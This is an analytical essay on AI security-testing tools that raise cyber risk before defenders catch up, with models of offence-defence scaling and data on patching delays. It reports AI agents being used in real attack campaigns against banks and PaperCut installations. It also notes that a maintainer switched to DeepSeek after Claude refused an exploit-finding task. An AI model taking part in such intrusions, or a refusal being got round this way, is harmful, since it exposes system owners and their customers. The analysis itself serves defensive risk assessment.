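# Capabilities that raise risk now and lower it later, and how to evaluate them

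## What does it mean for risk to rise first and fall later?

Some technologies make harm more likely when they first spread and less likely later, once the people they endanger also use them. The leading current example is software that finds security flaws in other software. An attacker can use it to find ways into a system, and the system's owner can use it to find the same flaws and fix them. If attackers use it before owners do, risk rises first and can fall later. Whether risk falls, how far it falls, and whether the later safety makes up for the earlier danger are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

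ARTEX, an AI agent for security testing, illustrates the early stage, when risk rises. A developer using the handle Autumn-27 published it in 2026 on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It automates penetration testing, which means attacking one's own network to find weak points, using outside language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. An FBI notice, summarised in gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026), traces hostile use back to at least August 2026, against targets in manufacturing, finance, government, energy, healthcare and several other sectors. From late September, at least nine South Korean banks either disclosed that they had been targeted or were named as targets in the local press. The security firm CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to one suspect, most likely a 26-year-old in China, who used ARTEX together with Anthropic's Claude Code. The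 developer made ARTEX closed-source on October 8, citing misuse, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).

By then the developer no longer controlled the code. For *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were offering ARTEX for anyone to download. Researchers later counted 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, of which 7,596 (about nine in ten) had first appeared after the code was removed from GitHub (The Hacker News, *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, 2026). Running a console is not the same as carrying out an attack, and some of these may belong to legitimate testers, but the count makes it hard to argue that the takedown stopped the spread.

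Attackers have long used security testing tools such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) describes ARTEX as following the same path much faster. HexStrike AI, a similar framework, drew criminal interest even faster in 2025. About two weeks after its sixth version came out, the security firm Check Point found criminals discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix networking equipment (SC Media, *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities*, 2025). These discussions do not confirm a break-in, but they show how soon attackers notice a new tool.

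Repair is slower. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as quoted by CyberScoop. The roughly 13,000 organisations in the study had fully patched only 26 percent of the critical flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the figures describe defenders before the AI models of 2026 arrived.

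A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability to attack. A patch is a change to the software that repairs the flaw, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet. One of the Citrix flaws, CVE-2025-7775, was a memory error that could let an outsider run code on the device without logging in. Attackers already had an exploit for it when the public learned of it on August 26, 2025. Check Point estimated that HexStrike could cut the time needed to write such an exploit from days or weeks to under ten minutes, but did not base this figure on a timed trial. Once a patch exists, such a flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it remains a vulnerability on every machine where the patch isn't installed.

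### Measuring risk along a path

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. A risk path is the hazard rate plotted against time. Its highest point is the peak risk, and the area under the path is the total risk, or cumulative hazard, usually written H.

H converts to a probability through e^(−H), which is the chance of escaping the harm. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper on pacing AI development, takes a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year, which gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The chance of escape is then e^(−0.12), or 0.887, which leaves a chance of about 11 percent that the harm happens. A monthly calculation gives nearly the same result, because escaping for the year means escaping in each of twelve months, with a chance of about 0.99 each time, and 0.99^12 is 0.886. Dividing the year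 into ever shorter periods brings this calculation closer to the exact rule. When the hazard rate h(t) changes over time, H up to a date T is the integral of h(t) from 0 to T, and the same rule applies.

H and the probability are nearly equal when both are small, as in this case, where H is 0.12 and the probability is 0.11. The gap between them widens as risk grows. Gan converts a 75 percent chance of catastrophe into an H of about 1.386, and H can rise without limit while the probability only approaches one.

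This analysis requires a defined harm. Gan's is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which can happen only once. Bank break-ins can recur, so H is more naturally read as the expected number of break-ins. If one break-in does not change the odds of the next, e^(−H) is the chance of having none. H does not measure how bad an event is on either reading. The theft of customer records and a week-long failure of the payment system would have different risk paths after the same release, and combining them into a single figure requires deciding how many thefts are as bad as one failure.

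A risk path also doesn't show what the release caused. Working that out requires a comparison path, which is the path risk would have followed if nobody had deployed the capability now, including what rivals would have done. For ARTEX, this path is hardly flat, because HexStrike was already in circulation and attackers had been getting faster for years. Google tracks the mean time to exploit, the average gap between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, the attack came before the patch. Yet Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of a year's investigations by Google's incident-response unit Mandiant, did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were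 the direct result of AI. Some of the harm of autumn 2026 would probably have happened without ARTEX, but we can only estimate how much, since nobody can observe a comparison path.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk builds up with the time spent in a situation. If a back door does not lock, every night adds a little to the chance of a burglary, and a month adds about thirty times as much as a night. Step risk comes from making a transition. Two people carrying a piano down a staircase may drop it on any flight, and resting for an hour on the landing hardly changes the odds. A constant state risk adds to H in proportion to the time spent, whereas a step adds a fixed amount however long it takes.

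EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Other things being equal, it is therefore better to end a state risk soon, whereas a step risk gives no general reason to hurry or wait. Many undertakings involve both. Gan compares AI development to a mountain expedition in which each day at high altitude carries one risk and each stretch climbed carries another. Climbing more slowly adds days at altitude without changing the danger of each stretch.

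Most of the danger after a release like ARTEX's is state risk, which grows with each day that attackers have the tool and a network remains unpatched. Installing the patches carries a smaller step risk, because a faulty update can bring down the system it was meant to protect.

### A hump, a passing rise and a lasting rise

The phrase "worse before it gets better" can describe several paths for the hazard rate. On a hump-shaped path, the rate rises and later falls below its starting level. In a passing rise, it rises and then returns to its starting level. In a lasting rise, it may fall somewhat from its peak but stays above its starting level.

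If the hazard rate would have stayed constant without the release, the extra total risk from the release is the area between the hazard curves with and without it, counted as positive where the release path is higher and negative where it is lower. On a hump-shaped path, this total grows during the dangerous period and shrinks afterwards, and the break-even date is the day it reaches zero. After a passing rise, the total stops growing but never shrinks, so the added risk is never offset. After a lasting rise, it keeps growing. Even on a hump-shaped path, the break-even date can be decades away if the peak is high and the later improvement is slight, and it may never come if the improvement wears out.

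A flaw-finding tool could produce any of these paths. Risk could follow a hump because defenders can use the tool as well as attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defender can use the same skill to find and patch vulnerabilities before an attacker reaches them. If programmers then introduce new flaws more slowly than defenders remove old ones, attackers end up with fewer flaws to exploit than before the release. If new flaws appear as fast as old ones disappear, the hazard rate may return to about its former level but fall no further. If many machines are never patched, or attackers keep a permanent advantage in speed, the hazard rate stays high. With ARTEX, people have so far seen only a rise, and all three paths start with one.

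The comparison path, meaning the course risk would have taken without the release, is seldom flat, which complicates the test. If a rival was about to publish a similar tool, risk would have risen anyway, so a release after which risk only returns to its old level might still come out ahead. If defenders were already improving, a fall below the old level may not be enough, because risk would have fallen that far without the release. The starting level therefore determines whether risk rose and then fell, but whether the later fall makes up for the earlier rise depends on the comparison path.

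*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies the same shape on a much larger scale, modelling the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation or permanently ruins it. The paper uses the term "existential risk Kuznets curve" for a hazard rate that first rises and then falls as technology advances, much as environmental damage does in some models of economic growth. It shows that survival over an unlimited future is possible only if the total area under the curve is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer. If the hazard rate settles at any constant level above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, even if that level is lower than today's. This is a stricter requirement than the one for bank security, where the aim is fewer break-ins over some span of years.

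Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard rate can fall as a society grows richer, because it has more to lose and is more willing to give up consumption for safety. They also report an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote in 2022 that believers in a temporary "time of perils" had mostly asserted that safety would follow, without a strong defence of the claim. The objection applies to software as well, since any forecast that risk will fall needs a mechanism and some sign that the mechanism is working.

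### The options, and whose risk they move

A developer or government that holds such a capability can release it to everyone, which starts the path at once. It can give chosen defenders access before general release; Bengio and colleagues note that some developers already restrict certain cybersecurity and biology products to vetted organisations. It can delay release, which keeps the world on the comparison path for now, or withhold the capability for good, which keeps the world on that path permanently. The comparison path includes whatever rivals do. It can also prepare defences before release. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of supporting vaccine technologies while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer.

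People can combine these options, and the effect of a delay depends on how they use the time. In Gan's model, extra time helps only to the extent that safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how productive that research is.

Withdrawing a tool after release is different from withholding it. The security company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI, another AI tool for penetration testing, after attackers abused it, but independent copies stayed available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Before publishing code that anyone can copy, a developer can still choose the comparison path and withhold it, but that option is mostly gone afterwards.

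Each option also moves risk from some people to others. When Autumn-27 closed ARTEX, the developer declared that it opposed any illegal use of the software and disclaimed responsibility for such use. The customers of the South Korean banks, whose personal data the attacker sought, had no part in the decision to publish. In its widest sense, total risk covers everyone the harm could reach, including these customers. If we count only the risk to the developer, to the tool's users or to one country, the same release can show a different pattern of risk over time.

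Even among defenders, the rise in risk lasts longer for some than for others. A bank that installs patches within days may be through the dangerous period in weeks, while a hospital with equipment it cannot update faces a lasting rise. A patch can widen the gap between them because it reveals where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, November 2026) reported that Google had uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them. With such a tool in circulation, a patch that makes the bank safer can make the hospital easier to attack. The average risk across the two may then fall while the hospital's risk keeps rising.

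## Why might one capability help attackers first and defenders later?

A flaw-finding tool can help one side more than the other even if attackers and defenders get it on the same day. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides' effort grows together. This balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, at given levels of effort. In the paper's models of software flaws and ground invasions, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker while effort is low and the defender once effort is high. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

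### A program with 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. Each finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The attacker therefore has 100·p·(1 − p) usable flaws on average.

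| p | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, flaws the defender repairs | Usable flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98 | about 1 |

When the attacker and defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly give the attacker more flaws to use. Once both can find nearly all the flaws, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. The number of usable flaws peaks at 25 out of 100, when each side finds half.

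Neither side has a head start in this example, so risk can rise even when defenders are as fast as attackers. It rises only if both sides start out finding fewer than half of the flaws. If they already find more than half, better tools help the defender from the outset. Starting from p = 0.1, the number of usable flaws climbs above nine and does not fall below nine again until p passes 0.9. Starting from p = 0.05, the number does not fall below its initial level until p passes 0.95.

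Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders barely hinder attackers by searching for flaws, because the two are unlikely to find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a similar result when effort is low. At p = 0.01, the defender has repaired only one in a hundred of the flaws the attacker finds. But that share grows with p, so Rescorla's conclusion may not hold for much better tools.

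### The contest success function

The example is based on a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of efforts: E[S] = F(A, D). A is the attacker's effort, D is the defender's, and S is the measure of success, such as territory captured or zero-days found. Effort can mean money spent or capability, such as the number of flaws a team can find. If it means capability, a better tool counts as more effort even if nobody spends more.

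Earlier writers often expressed the balance as a single ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. This definition assumes that scale has no effect, so $6 million would be just enough to defeat a defender who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe use two measures that can change as effort grows. The first is the attacker's expected success when the ratio between the two efforts is fixed. The second is the defender's effort divided by the smallest attacking effort that reaches a chosen level of success, so a higher value means an easier attack.

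For software with N flaws, they derive

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N,

where one unit of effort yields one expected discovery. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. With N = 100 and A = D = 100p, this becomes 100·p·(1 − p).

The second measure gives the same hump. To get one zero-day on average, an attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort when the defender spends 10, 2 when the defender spends 50, 10 when the defender spends 90, and 100 when the defender spends 99. The ratio of defending to attacking effort rises from 9 to 25, then falls to 9 and to about 1. Attacking takes more effort at every step, but in the first step the attacker's effort less than doubles while the defender's grows fivefold.

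### Armies, missiles and the conditions for the result

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion behaves much like the software case. The defender cannot tell which of the front's N points will be attacked, so it spreads its forces evenly across them. The attacker concentrates its forces at as many points as it can fill to the maximum useful density. Because fighting from cover is easier than advancing, the attacker needs several times the defender's strength at a point to break through, and military planners often assume three times.

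Garfinkel and Dafoe's graphs assume ten points of attack, at most one unit of force per point, and a defender whose every unit can stop two attacking units. If each army has one unit, the defender spreads its force evenly and the attacker sends everything to a single point. The tenth of a unit there destroys two tenths of the attacking force, and 0.8 gets through. With two or three units per army, 1.2 units get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, enough to stop the one unit an attacker can send there. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost. Germany exploited the gap in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

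From the two cases they extract four conditions, which together are sufficient for OD-scaling, though it can also arise without them:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can hold it (local defence superiority). A repaired flaw, for instance, is useless to the attacker.
- With enough effort, the defender can fully cover every point (defensive saturation).
- With less effort, there is likely to be some point where the attacker's coverage far exceeds the defender's (gap exploitation).
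- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them (aggregative success).

Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. In a standard model, the expected number of hits on a ship is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If P is 0.8, every surviving missile hits, and the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, then an attack with 10 missiles produces 2 hits on average, and an attack with 1,000 produces 200. To stop them all, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. In this case, growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker.

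### Unequal tools, overlapping finds and slow repair

The 100-flaw example assumes a fixed stock of flaws, equally good tools, separate searches and instant repair. Unequal tools can raise or lower the number of flaws attackers can use. If attackers find half of the flaws while defenders still find a tenth, attackers have 100 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 usable flaws, compared with a peak of 25 when the tools are equal. If defenders find half and attackers find a tenth, attackers have 5.

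The peak is lower when the two sides tend to find the same flaws. A correlation of 0.5 between their finds halves the number of usable flaws at every value of p, so the peak falls from 25 to 12.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may produce more overlap than human searchers do, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes the two extremes. If finds are random, a defending AI agent that blocks a million methods of attack can still lose to a weaker agent that knows a thousand, if the defender has missed one of those thousand. If the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker needs an agent at least as good as the defender's.

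The model also treats a flaw as gone as soon as the defender finds it, but a patch protects a machine only once someone installs it. Accounting for that delay changes the forecast considerably. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a summary of modelling at a Georgetown University research centre, estimates that technologies for writing exploits and patches instantly would leave 30 percent more systems exposed on the hundredth day than there would be without them.

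### New code refills the stock

Most software in use keeps changing, and changes bring new flaws. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the undiscovered flaws in a system as a pool that keeps refilling:

dU/dt = η − d − χ.

U is the number of undiscovered flaws. New code and changed settings add flaws at rate η, and searchers discover them at rate d. Flaws also disappear at rate χ without anyone listing them for repair, as when a company retires an old program. If η is zero, searching eventually brings U to zero, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Otherwise, new flaws keep appearing however good the search becomes.

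In Faghani's model, the discovery rate is proportional to the number of flaws left. Suppose programmers add 10 flaws a month, χ is zero, and searchers find 10 percent of the pool each month. The pool settles at 100 flaws. If AI triples the search rate, searchers find 30 flaws a month at first. The pool then shrinks until it settles at about 33, when searchers are again finding 10 a month. It stays that small only as long as the faster searching continues. If AI also triples the rate at which programmers add flaws, the pool returns to 100.

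Refilling therefore limits how far risk can later fall, and that limit determines whether the path is a hump or only a passing rise. Lohn expects AI to increase the amount of code that defenders must protect, and observes that people have been finding flaws at a rate consistent with an infinite supply, although the supply is probably finite. Garfinkel and Dafoe say their long-run forecast requires that defenders be able to find a significant majority of the flaws in their systems, and do so faster than new ones appear.

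### When one flaw is enough

The expected number of usable flaws can be a poor measure of risk, because an attacker may need only one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the defender must find them all. In the 100-flaw example, the chance that the attacker holds at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100. This is above 99.9 percent at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, then falls to 63 percent at p = 0.99 and about 10 percent at p = 0.999. Measured this way, the hump is closer to a plateau that drops steeply near p = 1, and a defender who goes from finding half of the flaws to finding nine-tenths gains almost no protection.

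But many break-ins require more than one success. Lohn points out that an attacker may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a system that looks for unusual behaviour, and that a mistake at any stage can end the attack. If an attack needs a usable flaw in each of three separate programs like the one in the example, the chance of having all three at p = 0.99 is 0.63³, or about 25 percent. Layers of defence therefore make the attacker's chances drop sooner, so defenders benefit before their search is almost perfect.

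### Attacks with no stock to exhaust

Social engineering attacks work by deceiving people, so they need no software flaw. An attacker who persuades a bank clerk to hand over a password has not used up any of a limited supply of flaws, and the bank cannot issue a patch that protects its other clerks from every false story. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave these attacks for future work.

Cunningham's working note on AI and the offence-defence balance uses simple models to show what happens when both sides get better at finding security holes. This favours defence if defenders can fix the holes they find, because the holes run out, but it favours attack if defenders can only monitor them, because defenders run out of attention. Old equipment that nobody can update is an example of the second case.

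Cunningham makes a similar distinction for forgery. A buyer who can test the quality of a cargo benefits from a better test, and a perfect test would end the fraud. But someone reading an email can judge only whether it looks genuine, and the forger can run the same detection software and revise the message until it passes, so a better detector may just lead to better forgeries. Cunningham guesses that AI will favour defenders in finding software flaws and attackers in targeted phishing (sending deceptive messages written for a particular person). Cunningham calls the theory very loose, but there is a sound reason to treat the two cases differently, since deception lacks the finite set of repairable points that OD-scaling relies on.

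Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that the AI research community cannot assume the same holds for its own publications.

### Chauvin's forecast

Chauvin's 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* applies this reasoning to current AI models. Searching for flaws used to take so much skilled labour that attackers and defenders each covered a small part of the code and seldom overlapped, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. Fuzzing, which feeds a program automatically generated inputs to make it fail, did not change this much because it takes a lot of work to set up for each project. AI can search widely with far less preparation. Chauvin's example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of flaws in software already in use. Chauvin expects sampling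 to become dense, leaving attackers with few zero-days that defenders have not also found.

Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws there. The estimate is high because Chauvin thinks severe flaws are often easy to spot once somebody reads the relevant code. Exceptions include some memory and timing errors, and perhaps weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

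In the 100-flaw example, a rate of 75 percent on both sides leaves about 19 usable flaws. That rate is past the peak, but it still leaves about twice as many usable flaws as p = 0.1. The true number could be lower, since Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who use the same AI model on the same code to find many of the same flaws. It could also be higher if many subtle flaws remain. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists both the number of flaws and AI's ability to find the obscure ones as unknowns. Chauvin's figure also applies only to the code the model reviewed.

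Chauvin is less optimistic about what happens after someone finds a flaw, and thinks that writing exploits strongly favours attackers. The one important defensive use of exploits is to show a program's maintainers that a reported flaw is real and help them decide what to repair first. In 2025, about 4,000 new flaws were rated "critical", while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added around 240 to its list of flaws known to be under attack. Chauvin attributes most of this gap to attackers' lack of time, which AI can remedy.

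Exploit writing should matter less as usable flaws run out, but Chauvin sees no such limit on intrusion, the work of moving through a victim's live network. Many people and small organisations have been safe because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time. Chauvin suggests that with AI doing the work, cybercrime could cost vulnerable people at least ten times as much, despite better defences. The forecast is therefore a temporary rise in zero-days, with a difficult 2026 and 2027 while people are slow to install patches, and possibly a lasting rise in intrusions.

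### Does a technology have a balance at all?

An essay from The Course Correct disputes that technologies inherently favour attack or defence. It treats the balance as a ratio of costs specific to one objective and one pair of opponents. In its invented example, a country must spend three times as much as its mountainous neighbour to seize half of the neighbour's territory, but need only match the neighbour's spending to seize all of it, because the neighbour has too few people to defend the whole. Even a border wall can help an attacker, since a hostile state may be more willing to release a disease on the other side if it is less likely to spread back. The essay concludes that the effects of any balance depend largely on strategy and geopolitics, and it favours alliances and political institutions over defensive inventions.

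Garfinkel and Dafoe would accept part of this. They too define a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and they mainly argue that the balance changes with the level of effort. In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they distinguish technologies that provide more of an existing capability from those that create a new kind of force. The effects of a new kind of force are harder to predict because both sides have to discover the tactics that suit it. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the advantage to defenders. OD-scaling is a claim about increasing an existing capability, such as finding more flaws of a familiar type.

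The objection is strongest where the same party both attacks and defends. The zero-day model treats everyone with an interest in patching as a single defender, but national governments may keep zero-days for their own operations. If a government finds a flaw and keeps it secret, other attackers can still find and use it. Better tools would then help defence less than the equation implies, by an amount that depends on the government's disclosure policy. The objection is weaker when criminals attack a bank, because attacker and defender are more clearly separate.

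Measurement has not settled whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the widespread belief that they do lacks both a clear concept of the balance between offense and defense and an empirical measure of it.

Lohn's review found no single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, nine for a defender's and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI at different levels of ability would affect each. For example, defenders can run large AI models on their own computers, while an intruder who uses much computing power inside a victim's network risks detection. But defenders also have to keep their systems running, which limits how often they can restart to install updates, and attackers can pick the weakest of many targets. Lohn calls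 these assessments preliminary.

Lohn's view of software flaws comes close to OD-scaling. If AI makes undiscovered flaws plentiful, attackers probably benefit more, but even better AI could favour defenders by producing provably secure software. Risk from software flaws can therefore rise and then fall even if there is no single answer for the whole domain. A bank forecasting its own risk would need separate estimates for flaws in its software and deception of its staff, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives it a reason to expect a later fall only in the risk from flaws.

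## How long is the delay before defenders catch up?

The adoption lag is the time between when attackers start using a capability effectively and when defenders do. Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model omits this lag, but in practice it can last months because defenders still have work to do after finding a flaw.

### Six stages for defenders, three for attackers

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch, test it, ship it to users and install it on every affected machine. The software's maintainers usually do the work until the patch ships, and then each organisation that runs the software has to test and install it. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit and reach a machine that still has the flaw. Attackers need nobody's approval, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm, whereas a faulty patch can stop a hospital's computers.

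AI speeds up all three of the attacker's stages. The IAPS policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) reports that even with older AI models, researchers had produced sophisticated exploits in hours rather than days or weeks. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) describes a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to write, test and run exploits. The campaign first ran code on a real victim's machine in under four hours and went on to compromise at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

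AI helps defenders most with finding flaws and somewhat less with confirming and repairing them. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, an open-source program for copying files to cloud storage. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, according to a comment quoted by Willison (2026) in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. About three quarters of the reports contained something worth looking at. Craig-Wood used AI tools to sort them and draft fixes, but still spent a huge amount of time on them. GitHub now takes three or four weeks to give each of the project's flaws a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, up from two or three days. Elsewhere, the backlog has forced some programmes that accept bug reports to close, including cURL's, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*.

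Installing the fix is the step that depends most on institutions and least on AI, because someone has to know which machines run the software, approve the change and find an hour when the machines can go offline.

Attackers can also skip most of the search by watching defenders work. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, shared a security fix for discussion. Such a discussion normally takes a few days, with a release within a week or two. About ten minutes after the fix was shared, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes, apparently from automated tools that monitor public code. Madhavapeddy then tried using AI agents to find the exploit, and reports that they could do so "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit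 Timeline*). Willison notes that Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused the task.

This is one maintainer's experience, and probing a system doesn't mean breaking into it. But if attackers need only a rumour of a flaw, they can start work while defenders are still discussing the repair, so careful public review now lengthens the delay before defenders catch up.

### Why the area equals the lag

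Suppose attackers take up a new tool gradually, and let A(t) be the share of them using it effectively by month t. Defenders follow the same curve L months later, so their share is A(t − L). The gap between the two shares is a rough measure of the extra danger in month t, and adding it up over time gives

∫ [A(t) − A(t − L)] dt = L.

Defenders reach 10 percent adoption L months after attackers do, and the same is true at 50 and 90 percent. The two adoption curves are L months apart at every height from zero to one, so the area between them is L, whatever their shape.

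The peak gap depends on the shape of the rollout. If defenders lag attackers by 6 months and each side's rollout follows a straight line over 24 months, a quarter of attackers have the tool when the first defenders get it. The gap stays at 25 percent until the last attackers have the tool, then closes over the next 6 months. If the rollout takes 3 months, every attacker has the tool before any defender does, and the gap stays at 100 percent for 3 months. The area under the gap curve is 6 months in both cases, so if a full gap adds 0.02 a month to the hazard rate, each rollout adds 0.12 to total risk. The peak addition is 0.005 a month in the slow rollout and 0.02 in the fast one.

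The result assumes that danger grows in proportion to the gap. If a gap twice as wide is more than twice as dangerous, for example because break-ins spread from one victim to the next, the fast rollout also adds more total risk. The result also assumes that the two curves have the same shape. If their shapes differ but everyone adopts eventually, the area is the defenders' mean adoption date minus the attackers'. Medians don't work here because they ignore how late the last adopters are. If some defenders never adopt, the area grows for as long as attackers keep using the tool.

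The same arithmetic works for a single flaw. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), a report by Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, adds up the number of unpatched machines on each day since attackers first had an exploit. Its main example is Follina, a flaw that let attackers run code through a Word document. Attackers were using it 30 days before its disclosure, and the average organisation took another 55 days to patch, for an average exposure of 85 days. With about 400 vulnerable machines per organisation, that is roughly 33,000 machine-days. The first 23 days after disclosure, when most of the patching took place, contributed only 19 percent of the total. The month before disclosure contributed 36 percent, and the slow patching after day 23 contributed 44 percent.

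### Measured times, and what they leave out

The most recent figures for attackers and defenders come from security companies, and they seem to contradict one another. Google's Mandiant unit and the website Zero Day Clock, whose figures IAPS reproduces, each report a mean time to exploit. The security firm VulnCheck instead reports a median, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) gives its figure for the first half of 2026. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives another median. The main figures for patching come from Qualys and from Verizon, whose figures are reported in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026).

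| Figure | Latest value | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant mean, from Kutscher | −7 days (2025) | Patch released | First attack |
| Zero Day Clock mean, from IAPS | 20 hours (April 2026) | Disclosure | Exploit |
| Rapid7 median | 5 days (2025) | Disclosure | CISA lists the flaw as under attack |
| VulnCheck median, from Infosecurity Magazine | 80 days (first half of 2026) | CVE entry published | First evidence of attack |
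| Verizon median, from CyberScoop | 43 days (year to October 2025) | Detection | Organisation has fully patched the flaw |
| Qualys median | 9 days (year to October 2025) | Detection on one machine | Repair of that machine |

All time-to-exploit figures leave out the flaws that nobody attacked, which are the great majority. Mandiant's statistics come from its own investigations of targeted attacks, so they over-represent victims who noticed an intrusion and hired a specialist. Its figure is also a mean, so a few flaws that attackers exploited for months before a patch can make it negative, even if many others were first attacked after their patches came out.

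The 20-hour and 80-day figures differ mostly because they cover different flaws. VulnCheck includes a flaw in the period when evidence of an attack first appears, however old the flaw is. About 30 percent of the 495 flaws in its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) had been public for more than a year. If the Zero Day Clock instead groups flaws by disclosure date, its newest figures are too low, because a flaw disclosed in March 2026 could not have shown a six-month delay by April. IAPS also describes the figure in one place as the time to a working exploit and in another as the time to confirmed exploitation, which can be much later.

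Still, most of the series agree on the direction. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, and Rapid7's was 8.5 days in 2024. One measure moved the other way, as the share of flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of the CVE entry fell from 28.93 percent in 2025 to 23.43 percent in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some of these flaws were not zero-days, because vendors had described them in public advisories before the CVE entry appeared.

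Verizon's figure of 43 days is longer than Qualys' 9 days because it covers an organisation's full repair of a flaw, while Qualys' covers the repair of a single machine. Qualys' median also leaves out machines not yet repaired. To include them, Qualys tracked the share of machines still vulnerable after CISA listed a flaw as under attack. In the year to October 2025, this share was 68 percent after a week, 35 percent after four weeks, 21 percent after thirteen weeks and 9 percent after a year. A year earlier, the figures were 60, 27, 15 and 5 percent.

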